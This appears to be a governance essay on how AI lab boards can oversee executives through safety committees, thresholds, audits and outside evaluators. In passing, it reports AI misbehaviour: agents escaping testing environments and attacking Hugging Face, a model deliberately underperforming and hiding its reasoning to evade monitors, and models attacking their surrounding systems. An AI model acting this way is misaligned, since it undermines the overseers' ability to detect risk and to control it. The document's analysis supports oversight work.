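When OpenAI restructured, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter provided some in May 2026, when he testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said it had also asked many other times for more data before its final review, which delayed the release, and that nobody had pushed back.

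The two delays and the requests for data are the best evidence that the committee does more than approve what it is shown. It may request data more often than it uses any of its other powers. But Kolter didn't say which models were delayed, how long the delays lasted or how many releases the committee had reviewed. He also spoke of requesting delays, and the company agreed to them, so the committee hasn't yet had to show what it could do if Altman refused.

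The decisions that led to the Hugging Face attack were about internal testing. On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and the attack followed later that month. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

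After the attack, OpenAI (2026) announced a review by the company and outside advisers "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee", and a spokesperson repeated this to Fortune (2026). Overseeing an investigation is useful, but by then there was nothing left to veto. The public record shows no other role for the committee in that summer's events.

OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. It held back certain larger runs for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says "we" did all of this and doesn't mention the board or the committee. In September, OpenAI again stopped testing and training its latest models. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, called that a good decision in an NPR interview, carried in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns*,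 but didn't discuss who had made it.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing that the model had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. The company wrote that it believed the safeguards were sufficient. Under the Preparedness Framework, Altman or his designate was responsible for that judgement. The committee presumably reviewed the release, since The Decoder reported in 2024 that senior management would brief it on safety evaluations for major models. OpenAI didn't say in its announcements whether the committee approved, objected or asked for more time.

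The evidence would have been hard for any lay director to judge. OpenAI tested whether models would attack the systems around them when their assigned task was very hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, tried to in 56 percent of one set of tests without its normal safeguards, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also discloses that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put anything incriminating in it. When researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI stresses that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to hide. A director can see that they cast some doubt on the finding that Astra never attempted an attack, but needs an expert's help to decide how much.

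In late September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. She gave the reasons for the decision but didn't say who made it. ITPro adds that OpenAI didn't say whether it would keep testing the model internally, so the company may have blocked only the release. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, praised the company's "seemingly unilateral" decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it.

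The committee may well have been involved in all of these decisions. If a director got a delay by asking an awkward question, there would be little record of it. But on the public record, the most cautious decisions of 2026 are examples of a company's management restraining itself, so we can't tell from them whether the committee could have stopped managers who wanted to proceed.

### What companies put in writing

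Other labs' policies are mostly vaguer about who can say no. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the policies of twelve developers in December 2025. Its 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its decisions. Total scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

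A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every point would have scored 54 percent. The gap between the median score and what copying the best would have earned was widest in governance, at 20 percent against 75. Companies can blame immature science for weak methods of measuring risk, but they already know how to set up a board committee. Only three of the twelve policies provided for one to oversee risk.

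Executives kept their discretion largely because the policies were loosely worded. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development, and they often didn't specify who had the final say or a veto. Several companies judged their risks relative to their competitors', so if every lab became more reckless, none of these companies would be breaking its own rules.

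These scores depend partly on judgement. The criteria come from a proposal led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study, and a company gets credit for making a commitment regardless of how good the commitment is.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the company's board a different role from that of OpenAI's committee. In the versions in force in late 2024 and 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but neither had to vote on it. The board did have to approve changes to the policy itself, after consulting the trust.

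Approving the rules suits directors who can't judge individual models, since they can take their time and hire help. But they can do little if the executive applies a good rule badly. They would hear about the decision in advance and could object, but the policy would let the executive go ahead anyway, leaving them only the power to dismiss him.

### Limits fixed in advance

A board can set a rule once instead of evaluating every model. With expert help, and while no release is waiting, the directors decide what test result would be too dangerous and what protections the lab must have if a model reaches that limit. When a new model arrives, they need to find out only whether it reached the limit and, if so, whether the protections are in place.

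OpenAI's Critical threshold is a rule of this kind. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI applied the rule to its flagship model, Astra, and delayed its release, which is a point in favour of thresholds. But the rule was incomplete. According to Not For Private Gain, the Preparedness Framework left the safeguards for Critical models to a later update, which OpenAI had not published when it put Astra in that category. OpenAI therefore chose the safeguards while the model was waiting for release, when the pressure to find them sufficient was greatest. A director with no technical training could have noticed more than a year earlier that the safeguards were missing.

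Many thresholds are also too vague for a board to apply. All twelve companies in SaferAI's study scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk they would accept, and their policies often relied on words such as "severe". A director still has to judge the model to decide whether a risk is severe.

The obvious objection to a fixed limit is that people will game it. An executive can influence which tests count, or have the team train a model until it passes them. Tests also become less reliable when a model may have trained on their material. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public test of hacking skill, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. This was sensible, but it meant that the company had written the test for its own model. A model that can hide its abilities makes the problem worse,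 because it could score below a limit that its real abilities exceed.

A board can make tests harder to game by having outsiders choose them after training has finished, and by setting the limit well below the point of danger. It can also keep the right to stop a model that passes, as OpenAI's committee does. To use that right well, someone on the board has to recognise when a passing score is misleading, so the board still needs expertise, though less often.

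### No release without a safety case

A board could also make "no" the default, so that the executive has to persuade the directors before going ahead. In most companies the executive goes ahead unless the directors find a reason to object, and directors who know little rarely find one.

The usual tool for this is a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For frontier AI, the argument usually takes one of three forms: the model can't do serious harm, the safeguards would stop it even if it could, or it is unlikely to try. Directors can usually tell which of these a company is relying on. OpenAI couldn't argue that Astra was incapable of serious cyberattacks, so it relied on safeguards and on the model's good behaviour. The finding that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors is directly relevant to the safeguards, and a board could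 refuse to consider the safety case until the company revised it to address that finding.

The directors still have to judge whether the executive's case is sound. If they accept any long, polished document the executive submits, the default of "no" will only delay approval until one is written. They could instead require the signature of a qualified reviewer whom the executive can't appoint or dismiss. They could also ask the company to state, before the tests begin, which results would invalidate its case.

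A default of "no" will delay many safe models. It can also make people less safe by holding up a fix for a flaw in a model they already use, so the board would need a faster route for repairs. The executive will then be tempted to call a new model an update so that it can take that route. But under this default, a busy or confused board delays a release instead of approving it. A mistaken delay is better than a mistaken approval when the lab can't reverse the release, though probably worse for a minor product.

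### When one objector is enough

Committees normally decide by majority, which works badly when few members can recognise a problem. Suppose each of five directors would spot 30 percent of dangerous models, an expert would spot 60 percent, and all of them would wrongly object to 10 percent of safe models. If they all judge independently, the result depends heavily on the voting rule.

| Who can stop a release | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped |
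|---|---|---|
| A majority of five ordinary directors | 16% | Under 1% |
| Any one of five ordinary directors | 83% | 41% |
| Either of two experts | 84% | 19% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the objector should be qualified. Two experts catch about as many dangerous models as five ordinary directors who can each stop a release, and raise less than half as many false alarms. Real directors don't judge independently, because they hear the same briefing and are likely to miss the same things.

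Permanently blocking nearly a fifth of safe models would be intolerable, so a single objection should lead only to a pause of perhaps two weeks. The objector would put the reasons in writing, the company would answer them, and the whole committee would then vote. An objector who was usually wrong would lose the committee's respect, which would help discourage unnecessary objections. The executive could also try to remove an expert whose objections were troublesome, so the expert would need a protected term.

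### Rivals and rewritten rules

Executives who oppose a pause often point out that competitors will carry on. In her NPR interview, Toner described the leading labs as racing each other without a settled science of how to develop AI safely. If another lab soon releases something just as dangerous, a board's veto may greatly harm its own company while protecting hardly anyone.

How much a veto protects depends on the kind of harm. Suppose releasing a model would do 100 units of damage, and there is a 70 percent chance that a rival will release an equally dangerous one next month. If each model does its own damage, blocking the first still prevents all 100 units. If criminals need only one such model, blocking the first prevents only 30 on average, though defenders still get an extra month to repair their systems. The argument that a rival will release a similar model anyway is therefore strongest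 for abilities that spread to everyone once a single model has them. It is weak for a lab's agents escaping from its own tests, because a rival's recklessness doesn't make those agents safer.

At OpenAI, an executive can also use the argument to get around the rule that directors must ignore shareholders' interests. He may not urge them to approve a risky model because the company will otherwise lose money, so he can tell them instead that a less careful company will get to AGI first. That is an argument about the mission, and the directors will find it hard to tell whether he is worried about the mission or the money. They could ask what evidence he has that the rival is close, and why a delay of a few weeks would decide who gets there first. In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. Not For Private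 Gain has asked the company to explain how it would carry out this promise.

An executive who finds a rule inconvenient may also change it. SaferAI found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with new laws in California and the European Union. Not For Private Gain considers it a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework. For example, it applies mostly to models OpenAI has released, while the older policy also covers models used internally. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, so a company has a reason to promise less in the document the state can enforce.

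The terms of OpenAI's restructuring protect the committee's authority better than they protect the thresholds in the Preparedness Framework. The Foundation must notify California's attorney general before any material change to that authority, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The published terms don't protect the framework this way, although the committee's unpublished approval right may cover changes to it.

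A board could deal with most of this by requiring management to get its approval before loosening a safety rule, and by applying the looser rule only to models whose training starts after the change. The chief executive could still argue that the old limit was too strict, but changing it wouldn't allow the release of a model that had just failed it. Directors can enforce these requirements without understanding the tests. At SpaceX or Meta, however, the chief executive could replace the directors who insisted on them.

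## How can a board learn what the chief executive does not report?

A board can enforce a safety limit only if it learns that a model has crossed that limit. Directors usually get such news from the chief executive or from people the chief executive brings to the meeting. They need another source for bad news that the chief executive hasn't noticed, has misjudged or would rather not report.

### From an engineer to a director

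Suppose an engineer at a lab sees strange network traffic and writes to her manager that nobody knows what is causing it and that it shouldn't be possible. The manager tells the head of security that the team is looking into some odd traffic, probably from a test. The head of security has forty such items that month and lists this one for the executives as a minor testing issue. A few weeks later, the directors read on a slide that there were no major security incidents.

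Each person in this example shortened the message for someone busier without lying, and the engineer's uncertainty was the first detail lost. Other facts are never passed on. The monitoring software may not record an event, or the engineer may not realise that it matters. An executive who understands that it matters may leave it out because a release is due.

A board with a second reporting channel can learn about problems that a careless manager or reluctant executive didn't pass on, but not about problems that nobody recorded or recognised. The second channel also adds little if it draws on the same source as the first. Suppose the board learns of 40 percent of serious problems through the ordinary channel, and an auditor would also find 40 percent. Together they would inform the board of 64 percent if they miss problems for unrelated reasons, but the total may still be only 40 percent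 if both rely on the same incomplete log.

### Before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI had three early signs of trouble. Unauthorised traffic appeared in May 2026, but engineers understood it only in July. On 27 June, staff saw no need to stop some suspicious activity. On 4 July, a server crashed. OpenAI announced the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

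In May, the board would have learned nothing useful through most of its channels. The engineers had no complaint to take to a hotline, and if a risk officer had asked, they would have given their own mistaken assessment. A rule that didn't depend on their judgement might have helped, such as one requiring staff to report any unauthorised traffic they still couldn't explain after two weeks. A board committee would then have heard about it in June at the latest. The directors couldn't have diagnosed the problem either, but they could have requested an outside specialist and asked why testing should continue in the meantime.

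By 27 June, staff had judged that the activity could go on. Someone outside the team could have reviewed that judgement, and the server crash a week later was an obvious time to do it. If the company had needed to tell the board before restarting a test that had damaged its own systems, a director could have asked who had checked the repair.

These signs are easy to pick out in hindsight, but a lab's staff probably see a lot of strange traffic, and directors who received every alert would soon stop reading them. A running total would be more useful. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint states that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026)). These cases are not 80 separate attacks, and each may have looked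 minor to the team that handled it, but a director with no technical training can see that 80 is too many to treat as isolated faults.

CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports California Attorney General Bonta's allegation that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the testing environment. OpenAI replies that he is singling it out over a challenge that every major lab has identified. No court has ruled on the claims. The suit names the OpenAI Foundation as well as the company, so it may eventually reveal what the directors knew.

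OpenAI responded to the attack with stricter controls on agents, more isolated test environments and more resources for stepping in quickly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). These measures should help staff notice and stop the next problem, but they don't determine who tells the board about it.

### Six ways around the executive

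The table sets out the main channels as a board would want them to work. Few labs have all of them.

| Channel | Who runs it | Who hears from it | What it can see | Who can close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | A head of audit | The board | Records, meetings and staff | The board, though managers can obstruct it |
| Risk officer | The officer | Chief executive and board | Incidents and risk assessments | The board alone, if the contract says so |
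| Meetings without the executive | The chair | Directors | Whatever invited staff tell them | The chair, by not holding them |
| Board's own advisers | The committee that hires them | That committee | Files that the company hands over | Managers, if they control the money or the files |
| Staff reporting line | Internal audit or an outside firm | A board committee | What employees know and dare to say | Managers, if they can punish its users |
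| Embedded evaluators | An outside organisation | The company and the public | What the agreement allows | The lab, by ending the agreement |

### Internal audit

Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's controls work and report to the board instead of to management. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) explains their role through the Three Lines Model, which most listed companies use. The teams that build and sell the products form the first line and manage their own risks. A second line of specialists, such as the risk officer's staff, helps and challenges those teams. The auditors form the third line and take no part in running the business. The head of audit tells the board how far it can trust what the risk officer reports to it about the size of the risks.

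At a lab, auditors could ask why the company ran some safety tests and not others. They could sit in when staff discuss the results, since the people who test a model often also built it and want to release it. They could also use interviews and documents to check whether the company had followed its safety policy. An auditor could do all this without being the lab's best researcher. For example, before the Hugging Face attack, an auditor could have asked what happened to reports of unexplained traffic and who was allowed to close them, without understanding the traffic.

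Schuett admits that it is hard to tell what internal audit would have changed in OpenAI's 2023 dispute. It would at least have made it routine to compare what executives told the board with the paperwork, which is ordinary work for an auditor. Helen Toner found out that a safety panel had not approved certain features because she happened to ask for the paperwork.

Schuett also lists three weaknesses. Auditors slow decisions down and annoy the people they examine. Senior managers find informal ways to influence them, even when they are formally independent. And few people know both auditing and AI, so he recommends that a lab train some auditors in AI and some AI specialists in auditing.

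When he wrote, no frontier developer appeared from public information to have an internal audit function. Listing on a stock market doesn't necessarily require a company to create one. The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have one, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed, does not.

### A risk officer whom only the board can dismiss

A risk officer works closer to daily decisions than an auditor and so hears about problems sooner. But the officer also helps make those decisions, so may be reluctant to tell the board that one was wrong. Evidence from banks suggests that risk officers matter when they have high rank and pay, which a lab's chief executive would normally set.

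A board could reserve the power to appoint, pay and dismiss the officer, and require a report whenever the chief executive overrules the officer's advice. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a different job, which still includes approving risk reports with the chief executive before the board sees them. *Trillion-Dollar Gamble on AI Doom*, published by Conservative Free Press, a weak source, reports that the board also receives the reviewers' feedback under the current policy. The feedback is useful to directors, but an officer who has just approved a report is badly placed to tell them it is wrong.

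Protection from dismissal doesn't stop an executive from leaving the officer out of meetings or moving the officer's staff to other work. Directors can watch for this by asking each quarter how many staff the officer has and which important meetings took place without the officer.

### Closed meetings and the board's own money

Holden Karnofsky recommends that boards regularly meet without the chief executive. If only the directors attend, they may do little more than compare what the executive has told each of them. The meeting is more useful if they invite the head of audit, the risk officer and one or two engineers whom the directors choose themselves. Tasha McCauley heard about the missed safety review in India from a chance remark after a meeting. A regular half-hour with staff would have been a better way to find out.

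Directors shouldn't have to ask the executive to pay for a second opinion on what the executive has told them. The board can approve an annual budget for its safety committee and order the company to give the committee's advisers, within a fixed time, any file they request.

The order matters as much as the money, as the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack showed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site in total, after OpenAI had at first allowed two. (Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI in a separate case.) The researchers had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

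People inside OpenAI argued about how much METR should see, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. Mia Glaese, the vice president for research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property, while the researcher Tomek Korbak warned that METR wouldn't get enough access. Both concerns were reasonable, and management settled the matter. If METR had been working for a board committee, it could have asked the directors to decide.

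### Three dismissals at OpenAI

All these channels depend on employees who are willing to talk. In September 2026, OpenAI's security team called in three safety researchers, Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had worked with METR on the Hugging Face inquiry. About a week later, it dismissed all three.

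OpenAI told the Journal that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and that it had not dismissed the three for raising safety concerns. Some of them had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on the app Signal. A spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company and never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Balesni had been arguing that labs should agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. He says he had permission to discuss this with Greenblatt and removed the company's secrets from the proposal before sharing it. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to reporters. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice. Wang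 says the company told her she was dismissed for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove her access, later opened one sensitive message by mistake, and reported it at once. The spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself.

Outsiders can't decide between these accounts without the investigation's evidence. Companies need to stop leaks, and an employee who works on safety can also break a confidentiality rule. But colleagues can't see the evidence either, so the dismissals could discourage reporting even if OpenAI was right about every fact. The three say the dismissals have already had this effect.

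Balesni says he had discussed his proposal with a board member, and the three wrote to the board in October, after losing their jobs. So they had an informal route to the directors. A board could strengthen that route by having its own lawyer review the evidence before the company dismisses anyone who has recently raised a safety concern. If the company's case was sound, the review would help the remaining staff accept the dismissal.

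### What the law and the accord require

California's SB 53, a 2025 law, protects staff responsible for assessing or managing serious safety risks at frontier developers. A company may not punish them for reporting a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the authorities, their superiors or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting process and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. They must share each report and the company's response with their directors at least quarterly, except any director accused in that report.

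This gives employees a way to reach the board, and they can enforce their protection in court. But the warning of May 2026 wouldn't have reached the board this way. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident, and an engineer puzzled by some traffic has no reason to believe it poses such a risk. Even a report filed in May might have waited until the next quarterly summary in August. The law also doesn't protect disclosures to outside researchers such as Greenblatt.

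SB 53 requires a large developer to publish how it uses outside assessors and how it governs itself, and California can fine the developer for not following what it published. The law doesn't require an outside audit or a board safety committee.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026, goes further. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it directly. A company that broke its promises could still face legal trouble if those promises misled people, since Bonta's case rests partly on the claim that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing.

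### METR at Anthropic

The accord added to a promise the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had made in September to let outside evaluators work inside their labs with access close to an employee's. Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had started work.

Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the designs of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices, but it can require cuts in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly dispute a cut without revealing what was removed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six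 METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues.

Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. A middle tier will give evaluators more information and let them publish without permission, subject to redactions.

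METR's terms are a clear improvement on those of a few months earlier. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discloses that in its spring pilot with several companies, a company could withdraw without readers ever knowing, at any point before it had approved the use of its non-public information.

Anthropic compares the new arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, objects that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of practice, while six people will spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. A bank also can't dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR and agreed to its access voluntarily.

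### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length on his site, thezvi.

A six-person team from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether OpenAI would notice. The team will publish two reports. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not redact anything merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

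METR will look for misbehaviour in a single training run, OpenAI's largest so far to use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges that the assessment is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. The two also plan a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but haven't agreed on its scope.

Transluce has six weeks to review the tests that OpenAI uses to check its models' behaviour after training. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although most of the company's 2026 incidents began with internal use. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, even if it is useful.

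He welcomes the agreements but doesn't think they provide the employee-like access Sam Altman promised. He points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Directors probably need to know that more than anything else, and internal auditors would be well suited to tell them.

Access to staff is another weak point. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee therefore couldn't safely tell an assessor in confidence that managers had misled the board. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack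 messages either.

Apollo also can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule keeps rumours out of the reports. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so, so that readers at least know something is missing.

### The case for secrecy

Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are supposed to solve this by seeing the evidence themselves and publishing their conclusions. OpenAI says no standards for embedded assessments exist yet. It says assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

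Leaks are a real risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Giving more people access to a model's design also increases the number of people a competitor or foreign government could target.

But secrecy can also hide what matters most. Reuters reported that the same technical details can be valuable to competitors and necessary for judging a model's risks, and that this had led to disputes and redactions. Balesni's concern about models with unreadable reasoning is an example, because it is about design, which even METR's team at Anthropic can't examine. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors also ask for time to fix a problem before anyone publishes it. That is standard practice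 for security flaws, because publishing one early helps attackers, but it makes less sense for a finding that managers ignored a warning, since nobody can exploit that.

The access has already produced results. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI redacted some of what METR could share. A similar exercise at Anthropic in the spring had also found weaknesses new to the company's defenders.

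### Who reads the findings first?

These agreements mainly serve two audiences. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, for instance, promises independent insights "to the company and to the public". In practice, "the company" probably means the managers and researchers who run the assessment. Directors who rely on the published version would read it after the company had cut material from it, and possibly after the release it concerned.

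Directors already have a duty to protect the company's confidential information, so trade secrets are a poor reason to keep anything from them. A board could require every evaluator to send its full findings to the board's safety committee when it sends them to management, and to meet the committee without executives present. The committee could also decide whether to renew each evaluator's agreement, so that evaluators wouldn't depend on the goodwill of executives they had criticised.

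In accounting, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act already makes the audit committee of a listed company responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the outside auditor. The committee must also give employees a confidential way to complain about the accounts, and it can hire its own advisers at the company's expense. The Korea Times opinion article *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026) suggests that securities rules modelled on the Act could require independent audits of a lab's most important safety controls. Auditors would have no agreed standard for a safe model, but they could check whether a required test took place and whether the board received the result.

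Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, argues that Anthropic is most exposed in its monitoring. He credits the company with writing its own rules early and explaining how it applied them when it held back its Mythos model. But he notes that in corporate scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, insiders knew long before outsiders did, and that companies often suppress failures instead of disclosing them. Anthropic warns investors that its monitoring doesn't cover every use of its models and that it may lose sight of its own processes as Claude writes more of the company's code.

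He is right to treat monitoring as a separate task, because the trust and the founders' shares determine who wins a dispute but don't ensure that anyone learns of a problem in the first place. Anthropic is trying to develop outside evaluators, and plans to put at least $1 billion over five years into a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to expand independent assessment. But by Anthropic's own standard, evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they evaluate, which makes a business partner on that scale an awkward choice. METR is better placed because it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. If Anthropic's safety and risk committee took over the agreement with METR, the chief executive couldn't end it over a report he disliked.

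## What changes when the executive's advantage comes from AI?

A lab's chief executive can use the company's newest models months before outsiders can, and can give those models work that employees used to do. The technology the board has to oversee may therefore make the executive harder to oversee.

### Models the directors can't use

Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. Employees who used the company's most capable internal model told METR they were on average about twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI. They had reported about half that gain a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

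People judge their own productivity poorly, though. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and such surveys rarely produce well-calibrated answers. But even a much smaller gain could matter in a boardroom. Suppose the chief executive asks an unreleased model to find the weak points in a release proposal and draft answers to the directors' likely questions. A director who prepares with the public model gets a worse analysis of the same papers, which creates a capability gap even though the executive has hidden nothing.

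A board can easily narrow an advantage that comes from AI. The lab can give the directors' own staff the same model as the executive on the same day, with a similar amount of computing power, whereas teaching a director from banking to judge safety evidence takes years. The main drawback is a higher risk of leaks. The directors would also need an assurance that the executive's office can't read the questions they ask the model.

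### More work than people can read

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how much of its research and development is now done by AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26 percent of this work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. About 30,000 AI agents ran at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

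An automated monitor checked each action before the agent took it. A second system flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reached a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the second system flagged one or two records in every thousand. That implies 50 to 100 million records a week, so people looked at roughly one in every one or two million.

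Anthropic reported all these figures about itself. It acknowledges that labs have no standard way to measure such things, and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries a risk.

The chief executive can't read 50 million records a week either, so the executive and the directors may be unaware of many of the same things. Both depend on whoever decides what the monitors should flag. If managers raise the threshold for flagging, fewer cases reach people and the board's quarterly report looks better, even though the agents behave as before. A board could require managers to get its approval before making such changes and to report case counts under both the old and new thresholds for a while.

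Auditors could also read a random sample of records that the monitors did not flag. If they read 3,000 and found nothing wrong, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 was bad. With 50 million records a week, up to about 50,000 could still be bad. Sampling can show whether the monitors miss common problems, but it is a poor way to find a rare and dangerous one.

### Two versions of a risk report

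METR spent eleven weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, according to passages Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speedup could show other developers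 how to go faster.

That argument doesn't apply to directors, and an earlier case shows why they should read the full version. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as significant but less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate of a factor of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97.

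METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR also thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A director who read only the public sentence might have assumed there was a wide margin. Reading the private version would have let even a director with no technical training ask what the company would do if its estimate was slightly wrong.

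### When the staff matter less

OpenAI's directors gave way in 2023 because nearly all the employees threatened to leave. AI could weaken such a threat. The Decoder describes an Anthropic scenario in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.

Replacing employees with AI agents would remove a check on the chief executive, because there would be fewer people who might refuse an instruction, warn a director or speak to an outside evaluator. Tasha McCauley learned of the missed safety review in India because an employee stopped her after a meeting. An AI agent doing the same job might not have approached her.

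If AI agents can keep the company running without most of its employees, a staff threat to quit would no longer stop the board from dismissing the executive. But the directors need control of the agents first. If the executive's closest allies control the computing accounts and the agents' instructions, the board could win the vote and be unable to operate the company.

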